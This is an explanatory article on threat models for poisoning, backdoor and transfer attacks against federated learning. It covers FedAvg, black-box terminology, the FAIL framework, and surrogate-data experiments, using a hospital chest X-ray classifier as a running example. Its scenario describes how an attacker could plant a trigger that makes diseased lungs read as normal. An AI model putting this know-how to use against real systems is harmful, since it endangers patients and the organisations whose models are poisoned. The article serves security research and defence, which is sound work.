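# Black-box threat models for attacks on federated learning: what attackers know about the task and what public data gives them

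## Federated learning, poisoning and what an attacker may know

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, called clients, can be phones, banks or hospitals. A central server coordinates the work and receives only the changes that each client's training makes to a copy of the model, not the photographs, transactions or patient records themselves. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre.

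This privacy weakens security. The server never sees the training data and so cannot check them, and a dishonest participant can teach the shared model something that its owners do not want. The attacker cannot see the other clients' data either, yet published attacks rely on widely different assumptions about what the attacker knows. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the assumptions behind it.

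### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a set of parameters $w_t$, the numbers that define the model. It picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, trains this copy on its own data for a few passes and returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more data:

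$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

Both sums run over the clients that took part. The average is the new *global model*, the shared model that the server builds by combining the clients' updates. The next round starts from this model. McMahan and colleagues call the procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Nine years later, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the most widely used aggregation algorithm.

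The weights follow from the aim of training. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss (a measure of error) of the model on client $k$'s data, then the average loss over everybody's data is $f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$, and this is what federated learning tries to make small. Suppose that every client takes part and makes a single gradient step of size $\eta$ on all of its data. The weighted average then equals the model that one step on the pooled data would have produced:

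$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t)$$

With several local steps the equality no longer holds, but clients and server need to communicate less often. McMahan and colleagues report 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with synchronized gradient descent.

Looking at each client's change to the model, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, is more useful to an attacker than looking at whole models. The new global model is $w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$. Suppose four hospitals train a chest X-ray classifier on 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 images, so their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If an attacker controls the smallest hospital, its change is scaled down to a tenth before it enters the global model, and the honest changes may counteract it. This dilution is the main reason why, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in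 Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), attackers rarely rely on bad data alone and often amplify their updates as well. Attackers can also exploit the weighting, since a dishonest client may lie about how many examples it holds.

Averaging the clients' models depends on a common starting point, so every client that trains in a round must receive the current model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images each and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either original model.

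Client data are usually *non-IID*, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. For example, one hospital may treat mostly elderly patients and another mostly children. These differences help the attacker, because an honest update from an unusual client can look as odd to the server as a malicious one.

### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers measure them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2), defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage. In *data poisoning*, the attacker controls part of the training data. In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the model's parameters, which in federated learning usually means that a client sends the server a manipulated update. A client that trains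 faithfully on poisoned data also sends a harmful update, so the distinction is whether the attacker interferes with the training procedure or only with the training data. An attacker who controls no client is normally limited to data poisoning.

Attacks also differ in their purpose. *Untargeted poisoning* lowers a model's overall accuracy without singling out a class. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an availability attack because it aims to make the model useless. A *backdoor* is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, a pattern the attacker adds to make the model output a chosen *target class*. The BadNets attack of 2017, the first backdoor poisoning attack according to the NIST taxonomy, used a small patch as its trigger. The attacker added the patch to some training images and changed their labels to the target class. The classifier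 learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned the class to any image with the patch. *Targeted poisoning* needs no trigger and changes the prediction for a few inputs the attacker selected in advance.

Nguyen and colleagues write the backdoor attacker's aim as an optimization problem with two parts. In slightly tidied notation, with $f_w$ for the model, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\varphi$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $\tau$ for the target class, it reads

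$$\min_w \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(x), y\bigr) \; + \; \sum_{x\in D_p} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_w(\varphi(x)), \tau\bigr)$$

The first sum, over ordinary examples $D$, keeps the model accurate on them. The second, over the examples $D_p$ that the attacker chose for poisoning, plants the backdoor. In federated learning the attacker cannot solve this problem for the global model directly. It can change only its own contribution, which affects the global model through averaging.

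Each of the two parts has its own measure. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\bigl|\{x \in \tilde{D} : f_w(\varphi(x)) = \tau\}\bigr|}{|\tilde{D}|}$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is a set of test inputs whose true class is not $\tau$. Inputs from the target class are excluded because, with ten equally common classes, a harmless and perfectly accurate classifier would otherwise score 10 percent by classifying those inputs correctly. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger; Nguyen and colleagues call it main task accuracy.

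A backdoor counts as successful only if the attack success rate and clean accuracy are both high. Suppose the consortium's classifier labels 900 of 1,000 triggered X-rays of diseased lungs as normal, while its clean accuracy has slipped from 89 to 88 percent. The attack success rate is 90 percent, and a routine accuracy test would barely reveal a problem. Untargeted poisoning is easier to notice because its aim is to lower clean accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues add that in federated learning it usually requires the attacker to control a large percentage of the clients. Most backdoors fade from the global model if the attacker's clients stop taking part.

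### Where the attacker stands

A backdoor attacker has to act during training, to make the model associate a trigger with the attacker's chosen output, and again at test time, to present the trigger. It therefore helps to record the attacker's position in the system separately from its knowledge. Five positions cover the cases of interest.

| Position | What the attacker can change | What it sees of the global model |
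|---|---|---|
| Outside data supplier: never joins training, but honest clients collect its data | Some of the examples that honest clients train on | Nothing during training |
| Fake client: a participant that the attacker created, with no genuine data | Its own updates | Every version that the server sends it |
| Compromised client: a genuine participant under the attacker's control | Its own updates and its own real data | Every version that the server sends it |
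| Server | The averaging step and the model that goes out to clients | Every version, and often each client's update |
| User at test time | The inputs it submits | Predictions, or the final parameters if the model runs on the user's device |

The entry for the server depends on whether the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server only the participants' combined update. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the same qualification in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* when they list what participants, servers and external attackers can do.

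An outside data supplier has the least control. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) give the example of a malware author who can get a file into a malware detector's training set, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it malicious or benign. Attacks under this restriction are called clean-label attacks, and they typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that can also change labels. A client, by contrast, labels its own data, and nobody else sees the labels.

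An attacker's position in the system sets a minimum for what it knows, but it may know more. For example, a data supplier might also be a former employee with a copy of the training code. Conversely, the operator of a compromised client has access to the model but may ignore it and only swap labels.

### What "black-box" means

In security research generally, a black-box attacker cannot see inside the system, while a white-box attacker sees everything. A federated client has the complete global model but none of the other clients' data, so it fits neither description. Authors classify such clients differently, and the same attacker can have three different labels across papers.

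One group of surveys defines the terms by what the attacker knows about the model. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), black-box means that the attacker cannot inspect the parameters before or during the attack, which is "generally *not* the case in federated learning" because all participants receive the model. It also has a stale white-box category for an attacker who can inspect only an outdated version. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) reserves black-box for an attacker who can submit inputs and read the results, and classes most attacks on federated learning as white-box. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) defines white-box as complete knowledge of the system except for the private data, so clients qualify almost automatically. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) equates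 white-box with client-side knowledge. It treats knowledge of how the server aggregates updates as additional white-box information that is unrealistic to assume.

Nguyen and colleagues use "black-box" quite differently. Their black-box attacker has "no knowledge about the target model" and can only replace its local data. A white-box attacker can also manipulate local training settings, and a "full-box" attacker has complete control over local training. These categories differ mostly in how much the attacker controls. The "no knowledge" condition is hard to apply to a client, because a client that takes part in training has received the model.

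The difficulty is visible in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of sixteen attacks. They mark three as black-box in their table but name only two in the text. One of the three is the edge-case attack, in which the attacker mislabels unusual images, such as Southwest Airlines planes marked as trucks, expecting honest clients to have very few similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that such methods often need some knowledge of the overall data distribution. They class PoisonGAN as full-box, although its attacker uses the global model to generate imitations of other clients' images and need not know those clients' data distribution. The full-box attack therefore requires less knowledge of other clients' data than the black-box edge-case attack.

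Raj P V and colleagues use black-box to mean that the attacker has limited knowledge and white-box to mean that it has complete knowledge, which can extend to the training data, the feature space, the learning method and the parameters. They add that an attacker can move from black-box to white-box over the course of training. This is partly right, since a client receives a new global model each time the server selects it, but it overstates the change at both ends. By their own list, a participant can observe the global model, so it does not begin with nothing. It also does not gain the other clients' records in further rounds, except to the extent that it can reconstruct them from the model.

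The NIST taxonomy has a stricter definition of white-box attacks and a more useful category for attackers with partial knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues require a white-box attacker to have full knowledge, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of training). A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge but may be able to query the model. Everything in between is gray-box. One of their gray-box examples, an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, fairly describes a federated client.

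Yet the same taxonomy calls label flipping, in which the attacker gives training examples wrong labels, a black-box poisoning strategy. A compromised client that flips labels is a gray-box attacker because of what it can see, but its attack is black-box because it does not use that information. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from confusing what an attacker can see with what its attack uses. The table applies each definition to one case, a compromised client that receives the global model as usual and alters only its own data.

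| Source | What decides the label | Label for this client |
|---|---|---|
| *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* | Access to the parameters | White-box |
| *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* | Access beyond queries | White-box |
| *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* | Knowledge of the system, private data excepted | White-box |
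| *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* | Client-side knowledge | White-box |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Control over local training | Black-box |
| Raj P V and colleagues | Amount of knowledge so far | Between black-box and white-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Knowledge of the whole system, training data included | Gray-box |

### The FAIL model

The problem is older than the study of federated backdoors. Suciu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that one prominent black-box attacker knew the full set of features on which the victim's model relied, while another had access only to the raw data. They proposed to describe attackers along four separate dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

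- Features: which attributes of an input the attacker can read. Formally, this is the subset of features $x_i$ of an input $\mathbf{x}$ that are readable.
- Algorithms: the learning algorithm $A'$ that the attacker uses in preparing the attack, which may differ from the victim's algorithm $A$.
- Instances: the labelled examples $S'$ available to the attacker, which may overlap with the victim's training set, approximate it, or come from somewhere else entirely.
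- Leverage: which features the attacker can modify, as opposed to read.

Each dimension raises questions for the experiment's designer. The questions about instances are whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the examples it knows are enough to train a decent classifier. The questions about leverage are which features the attacker can change and what side effects those changes have. The designer can then weaken the attacker along one dimension at a time.

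Suciu and colleagues did this first with an existing evasion attack, which alters an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The victim was a small network for handwritten digits. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded in 80 percent of attempts. They then restricted the attacker's knowledge of the features by cropping the borders of the images it could see, which removed 32 percent of the features in one experiment and 62 percent in another. The attack appeared to succeed in 67 and 86 percent of attempts, respectively, on the attacker's own model but succeeded in only 3 and 7 percent on the victim, so the attacker would badly overestimate its chances.

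The researchers ran similar tests on StingRay, their own targeted poisoning attack, which inserts slightly altered but correctly labelled training examples. Its success rate on the victim stayed above 60 percent against an image classifier when part of each image was hidden from the attacker, but did not exceed 13 percent against an Android malware detector when part of the feature set was hidden. The same kind of ignorance can hinder an attack only slightly in one application and almost defeat it in another, so describing the attacker's overall knowledge with a single word leaves out too much. None of these experiments involved federated learning, and the percentages do not carry over to it.

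### A knowledge profile for federated learning

FAIL needs some adaptation for federated systems. Leverage describes control, which in federated learning follows largely from the attacker's position. Knowledge of the model needs more detail, because a client may have the exact parameters from one round and never see those from the next. The server's defences also need an entry, since they determine what happens to an update after it arrives. The resulting *knowledge profile* uses six headings to list what the attacker knows and can see.

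- Task: what the model is for. The *task semantics* comprise its domain, the kind of input it takes and the meaning of its classes.
- Classes: the complete list of labels, or perhaps the target class alone.
- Data: real examples from a client, public examples with the same classes, or *public out-of-distribution data*, which means public data from the same general domain but with other classes or from another source.
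- Model: the architecture, the parameters (current or outdated), or only the ability to submit inputs.
- Training method: how clients prepare their data and train, and how often they take part.
- Defences: how the server combines updates and which of them it rejects or limits.

*Surrogate data* are data that the attacker uses in place of the clients' private data. A *surrogate model* is a model that the attacker trains on surrogate data and uses in place of the global model, either because the attacker cannot see the global model or because it wants to experiment before joining.

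Suppose the four hospitals issue a press release in which they name the members and announce a classifier for frontal chest X-rays with four possible outputs: normal, pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They also explain that they train it by federated learning so that no image leaves its hospital. An outsider with only this announcement and an internet connection would have the following profile.

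| Entry | What the outsider can read | What it can guess or download | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting frontal chest X-rays by finding | Typical image format and resolution | The exact preparation of the images |
| Classes | All four names | Which errors would do most harm, such as "normal" for a sick patient | How radiologists settle doubtful cases |
| Data | Which hospitals contribute | Public chest X-rays, some with the same labels | The hospitals' images and how common each finding is in each hospital |
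| Model | That it is an image classifier | A standard image network, possibly one that somebody has already trained on public photographs | The architecture actually chosen and the parameters |
| Training method | That it is federated | FedAvg, as the most common choice | Training settings, the number of rounds, and who takes part in each |
| Defences | Nothing | Some limit on unusual updates | Whether there is any such limit, and how it works |

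The outside attacker learns almost everything about the task and classes without effort. A hospital consortium can hardly keep them secret, since doctors and patients have to know what the classifier is for. Under the NIST definitions, this attacker is close to black-box, and it cannot even query the model until somebody deploys it. But it knows what the target class means and can collect pictures of it, which the phrase "minimal knowledge" does not convey.

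Changing the attacker's position changes only some of the entries. If the consortium admits a clinic that exists only on paper, this fake client receives the architecture, the current parameters and presumably the training software, which fills in the model entry and much of the training entry. The data entry does not improve, because the clinic has no patients and still depends on public images. An attacker who takes over the smallest hospital gains 10,000 real X-rays with real labels, but these reflect that hospital's patients and equipment, so the attacker learns little from them about the 90,000 images elsewhere. Neither client automatically learns how the server treats its updates. A radiologist who uses the finished classifier sees its predictions and can submit altered images, but cannot affect training because it has already ended.

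A data supplier would be in the weakest position. It might publish annotated X-rays and hope that one of the hospitals adds some to its training set. It would have the same profile as the outsider, and the hospital's radiologists might relabel or discard the X-rays.

For most of these attackers, the entry for data is the doubtful one. McMahan and colleagues recommended federated learning for tasks where the clients' own data have a clear advantage over the proxy data available in a data centre. They expected the language of private messages to differ from that of Wikipedia, and the pictures on people's phones to differ from those on Flickr. If that is right, people tend to choose federated learning for tasks where public data are a poor substitute for private data. The difference is smaller in the consortium's case, because a collapsed lung looks broadly similar in any hospital. But scanners,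 patients and labelling habits vary, and an attacker who prepares on downloaded X-rays cannot directly measure how much.

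## Why an attack built on other data can work on a federated model

An attacker who prepares on downloaded X-rays needs some of that preparation to carry over to the hospitals' classifier. Researchers call this *transfer*, but they use the word for three different events. The kind of transfer an attack relies on determines how closely the attacker's data must resemble the clients' data.

### Three meanings of transfer

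In *test-time transfer*, the attacker targets a model that nobody has poisoned. An image classifier's output often changes sharply when many pixels are altered slightly in the right direction. The attacker can search for such an alteration on a surrogate model, add it to an input and submit the result, called an *adversarial example*, to the victim model. If the victim model misclassifies it too, the attack has transferred. Public X-rays help only to the extent that a model trained on them responds to small changes in the same way as the hospitals' model.

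*Trigger learning* happens during training, as in the BadNets attack. A grey square in the corner of an X-ray means nothing to a clean classifier until poisoned images pair it with the label "normal". A short calculation shows what has to match. Suppose a client with weight $n_k/n$ takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a poisoned example, the image $\varphi(x_p)$ with the label $\tau$. To a first approximation, this step changes the global model's loss on a later triggered image $\varphi(x_t)$, measured against the same label, by

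$$-\,\eta\,\frac{n_k}{n}\;\nabla_w \ell\bigl(\varphi(x_t),\tau\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_w \ell\bigl(\varphi(x_p),\tau\bigr)$$

If training on the two examples changes the parameters in similar ways, the loss falls and the backdoor grows stronger. This is likely even when the X-rays come from different hospitals, because the examples share the same square and label. The formula does not include a surrogate model, and an attacker who controls the labels and uses a fixed square does not need one.

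The same formula shows why clean-label attacks are harder. If the poisoned image is a normal X-ray correctly labeled as normal, the model may already classify it correctly and confidently. The loss on that image is then close to its minimum, so the gradient on the right is small and the model learns little about the square. The attacker needs a stronger trigger, and surrogate data can help design one, as in the Narcissus attack, which the next section covers.

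*Transfer across clients* is whether a backdoor already in the global model works on each client's data. The trigger may fail on images from a hospital whose patients and scanners differ from those behind the poisoned examples, for instance if the model learned to react to the square only on images with a dark border. Some systems also let each client continue training the global model on its own data, which may weaken the backdoor more at one client than at another. Transfer across clients depends on how similar the attacker's data is to each client's data. Experiments with the CollaPois attack, described later, measure the effect of this similarity.

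Evidence for one kind of transfer is poor evidence for another. The square is useless as an adversarial example but may be an excellent trigger. Some patterns fool a model without any poisoning, so an experiment on backdoors should also test its trigger on a clean model. If the trigger sends 30 percent of images to the target class on the clean model and 90 percent after poisoning, the poisoning accounts for only 60 of the 90 percentage points.

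### How much a surrogate model is worth

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used a linear approximation of the loss to derive a simple formula for how much less effective a test-time attack is when the attacker builds it on a model other than the target.

Let $w$ be the victim's parameters and $\hat w$ the surrogate's. For an image $x$ with the true label $y$, write

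$$g = \nabla_x \ell(y, x, w), \qquad \hat g = \nabla_x \ell(y, x, \hat w)$$

These are *input gradients*. Each has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel changes. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose length may not exceed a budget $\varepsilon$, so $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. For small changes, the victim's loss becomes

$$\ell(y, x+\delta, w) \approx \ell(y, x, w) + \delta^{\top} g$$

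An attacker with full knowledge would make $\delta^{\top} g$ as large as possible. Without access to $g$, the attacker maximizes $\delta^{\top}\hat g$ instead. A product of this kind is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $\hat g$ and uses the whole budget:

$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2}$$

Putting this perturbation into the victim's loss gives the gain

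$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is the gain with full knowledge. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the full-knowledge gain that the attacker keeps.

With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a victim's gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.6 between that gradient and the perturbation, the attacker raises the victim's loss by about $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, compared with $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$ with full knowledge. To match full knowledge, the attacker would need a budget of about 0.83, which would make the change to the image more visible. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, which is substantial agreement for a digit image with 784 pixels. Two random directions in that space typically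 have a cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value, so a random perturbation would barely raise the loss.

In the formula, only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, not its length. The length of the victim's gradient still matters, and it limits the attack's effect whichever surrogate is used. Demontis and colleagues found that, among models trained with the same algorithm, simpler and more strongly regularized ones tend to have smaller input gradients and to be harder to attack. Regularization here means a training penalty that favours smoother models.

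A higher loss does not guarantee a misclassification. A gain of 0.6 may be enough for an image the model classifies with low confidence, but far too little for one it classifies with high confidence. The approximation also gets worse as the perturbation grows, unless the loss is nearly linear. An attacker who wants one fixed pattern for many images has to follow the average of their gradients. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so a fixed pattern raises the loss less per image than a tailored one.

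Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on several types of classifier. In one experiment the victim learned to tell handwritten eights from nines on 5,900 images, and the attacker trained surrogates on 5,900 different images without ever querying the victim. Attacks tended to transfer better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the victim's. They worked about as well when the simpler surrogates had only a fifth of that data. Better alignment also went with better transfer for Android malware detectors. But in both cases the attacker's sample came from the same collection as the victim's, so the experiments show that an attack can work with little data but don't test whether that data can come from a different source. The attacker also cannot compute the cosine used to measure alignment, because that requires the victim's gradient.

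One explanation for the advantage of simple surrogates is that they are more stable. A complex model's loss changes more when the model is retrained on another sample, so an attack fitted to its irregularities is less likely to work on other models. Later findings on the choice of surrogate are mixed. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks built on surrogates that had learned to resist adversarial examples transferred better than attacks built on ordinary surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by their resistance and found no consistent relation between resistance and transfer. These results are compatible because the first paper compares defended models with undefended ones, while the second compares defended models with each other.

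The formula extends to untargeted poisoning with one substitution. The attacker now perturbs a training example $x'$ and wants to raise the loss $L$ on clean validation data. The example affects that loss only through the parameters $w^\star$ that the victim learns from it, so the relevant gradient is

$$\nabla_{x'} L = \Bigl(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x'}\Bigr)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

The attacker again computes this gradient on a surrogate, and the attack keeps a fraction of its effect equal to the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. Demontis and colleagues tested this with 500 clean training digits and up to 125 poisoned ones. The best surrogates were usually regularized about as strongly as the victim. In some cases, attacks prepared on a surrogate did more damage than attacks optimized on the victim itself, which is impossible under the first-order formula.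 They explain that the surrogate was smoother, so the search was less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. Neural networks were fairly robust against poison prepared on simple linear surrogates. None of these experiments planted a trigger.

### Four kinds of similarity

An attacker's surrogate data may resemble the clients' data in some ways but not others. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes each client $k$ by a distribution $P_k(x, y)$ over inputs and labels, and the surrogate data can be described the same way. These distributions can differ in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Two models can also differ internally after training on the same data.

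| Similarity of | What agrees | How an experimenter can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The general appearance of the inputs, $P(x)$ | Train a classifier to tell the two sources apart; accuracy near chance means that they are close |
| Classes | The list of labels and the rule for assigning them | Count the shared labels; let both groups of annotators label the same sample and compare |
| Class proportions | The share of each class, $P(y)$ | Compute a distance between the two sets of shares |
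| Learned representation | The internal features that the two models compute for the same input | Run both models on the same inputs and compare the features |

The simplest distance between class proportions is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose an attacker's X-rays are 40 percent normal, 30 percent pneumonia, 20 percent pleural effusion and 10 percent pneumothorax, and a hospital's are 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent. The distance is $0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30$, on a scale from 0 to 2. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of such measures, also lists the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares, and the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. These two also apply to distributions of input features.

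Two datasets can have the same class names but different criteria for assigning them. An X-ray may be labeled "pneumonia" in one dataset because a radiologist saw a shadow, and in another because a laboratory test confirmed an infection. A surrogate trained on the first dataset would then learn a somewhat different decision boundary from a victim trained on the second, even if the images looked alike and the class proportions matched.

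In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied some of these factors separately. They collected images for three two-class tasks (bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women) once from Bing and once from Google. They then trained 72 models, none of them federated, with three architectures and four class ratios, from equal shares to 20/80. They ran about 13,000 tests of evasion attacks between these models.

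A mismatch in architecture weakened attacks the most, and many almost failed when the surrogate and victim had different network designs. With the same design, attacks could still work well when one model was trained on images from Bing and the other on images from Google. This is encouraging for an attacker with public data, but both collections were web photographs that the same researchers had cleaned by hand, so the domains were close. Alecci and colleagues also conclude that the data source matters, but their evidence does not fully support this. They compared attacks that used Bing images to target Google-trained models with attacks that used Google images to target Bing-trained models. Both cases are mismatched, so the comparison cannot show how much a mismatch weakens an attack. For photographs of men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models did better, but those models were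 also less accurate to begin with.

Class proportions clearly affected which errors attackers could cause. With a 20/80 ratio, they could easily make the victim model mistake images of the rare class for the common one, but the reverse was very hard. If the same holds for the X-ray classifier and "normal" is its most common class, then making it label a diseased lung as normal is easier than the reverse, and also more harmful. This is an extrapolation, because all three tasks had only two classes.

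Alecci and colleagues also dispute the advice to use simple surrogates, because parameter counts did not predict which of their three architectures worked best. But Demontis and colleagues had warned against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms, and much the same objection applies to comparing different architectures by parameter count.

Similarity of representation matters for a narrower class of attacks. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal features. Suppose a network computes features $h(x)$ and then a score $v^{\top}h(x)$. A second network can compute features $Q^{-1}h(x)$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, and compensate by using the weights $Q^{\top}v$. The two scores are equal for every input:

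$$(Q^{\top}v)^{\top}\,Q^{-1}h(x) = v^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}h(x) = v^{\top}h(x)$$

Any altered image therefore has the same effect on both networks. But if the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the features, the first score changes by $v^{\top}\delta$ and the second by $v^{\top}Q\delta$, which generally differ. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the features have 512 dimensions, the change in the second score is on average only about 3.5 percent of the size of the change in the first, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

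Gupta and colleagues then trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Perturbations of the image transferred with similar or slightly lower success, while perturbations of internal features transferred much worse. They found, however, that feature-based attacks could transfer between larger models whose representations were closely aligned.

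An outsider who only alters pixels does not need a surrogate whose internal features match the victim's, provided that the surrogate responds to inputs in a similar way. An attack that manipulates features does need them to match. An attacker who is a federated client has an advantage because all clients start each round from the same global model, so their features have less chance to diverge than those of networks trained independently. Some popular measures of representation similarity can overstate the match because they ignore rotations. They would rate $h(x)$ and a rotated copy as identical, although a feature-based attack built on one would probably fail on the other.

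### An attacker with some of the clients' data

Two studies have measured how well test-time attacks transfer to federated models. In both, the attackers follow the training procedure honestly, without poisoning or planting a trigger, and use altered images only when they want a model to misclassify them.

Li, Gao and Wang (2023, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*) assumed that a group of dishonest clients takes part in training as usual, then pools its data to train a surrogate. These clients have real data but no access to the global model, whereas clients are usually assumed to see every version they receive. Li and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, where encryption and packaging keep the phone's owner from accessing the model that trains on the phone. In the knowledge profile, the data entry is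 partly filled and the model entry is empty.

The experiments divided CIFAR-10 equally among 100 clients and trained two federated models, ResNet50 (a large image network) and a small convolutional network. Training stopped when clean accuracy reached 90 percent for ResNet50 and 75 percent for the small network, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparisons. The measure was the *transfer rate*, which is the share of altered images that fool the federated model, among those that fool the surrogate and whose originals both models classify correctly. Unlike the attack success rate used for backdoors, it counts any wrong class and excludes attacks that fail on the surrogate.

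A surrogate trained on 20 clients' data reached a transfer rate of 90 percent against ResNet50, while one trained on all 100 clients' data reached only 72 percent. For the small network, the rate was 50 percent with 20 clients' data and 57 percent with all 100. With one or two clients' data, the rate against ResNet50 was about 3 percent. Li and colleagues raised it to 36 percent with one client and 48 percent with two by starting with a surrogate already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and adding varied copies of the clients' images. A stronger attack method exceeded 80 percent with only three clients' data.

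Surprisingly, more data made the attack less effective. Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on little data is inaccurate, and that once it is accurate enough, the difference between centralized and federated training becomes the main obstacle. To test this, they divided the attacker's data among clients and trained the surrogate by federated learning. Its transfer rate then kept rising with more data and reached 99 percent. The attacker did not need to know how the data had actually been divided, because a random division worked about as well.

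Two further comparisons matter more for an attacker with only public data. Surrogates trained on images from the same distribution as the clients' images, but not on the clients' actual images, did less well. Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in a hundred other classes, were ineffective. Li and colleagues conclude that having real training data is crucial. This is hard to reconcile with the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, where a separate sample from the same source was enough, although telling eights from nines is much easier than sorting photographs into ten classes. The benefit of ImageNet also counts against reading the conclusion strictly. Public photographs did not replace the clients' data in that experiment, but they made a small amount of it far more useful.

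Federated training gave some protection. Attacks built on a surrogate trained centrally on all the data transferred to another centrally trained ResNet50 at a rate of 91 percent, but to a federated one at 72 percent. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 83 and 54 percent. Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the spread of data across clients and the averaging of the clients' models. They report how strongly each is related to the transfer rate as a Spearman coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

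| What changes | ResNet50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| More clients share the same data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| More classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Class proportions more alike across clients | 0.59 | 0.07, not significant |
| Client dataset sizes more unequal | −0.44 | 0.05, not significant |
| More clients averaged per round, surrogate trained on all data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| More clients averaged per round, surrogate trained on 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

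Negative values mean the transfer rate falls. Greater heterogeneity reduced transfer to ResNet50 by every measure, but two of the measures showed no relation for the small network. Averaging had a more consistent effect, and the downward trend also appeared with three aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates.

Li and colleagues add theoretical support, but it is weaker than the experiments. They derive a lower bound on the cosine used by Demontis and colleagues, and this bound shrinks as client data become more heterogeneous. The actual cosine need not shrink with it, and the proof applies to a simple quadratic model with a single best solution, not to a deep network. They also show that averaging the *outputs* of $n$ models divides one component of their error by $n$, but FedAvg averages *parameters*.

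Most of these experiments trained the surrogate centrally on the full dataset and varied heterogeneity only by changing how the victim's data were divided among clients. The results therefore concern how the victim was trained, and do not show what happens as the attacker's data become less like the clients' data.

### An attacker with its own model

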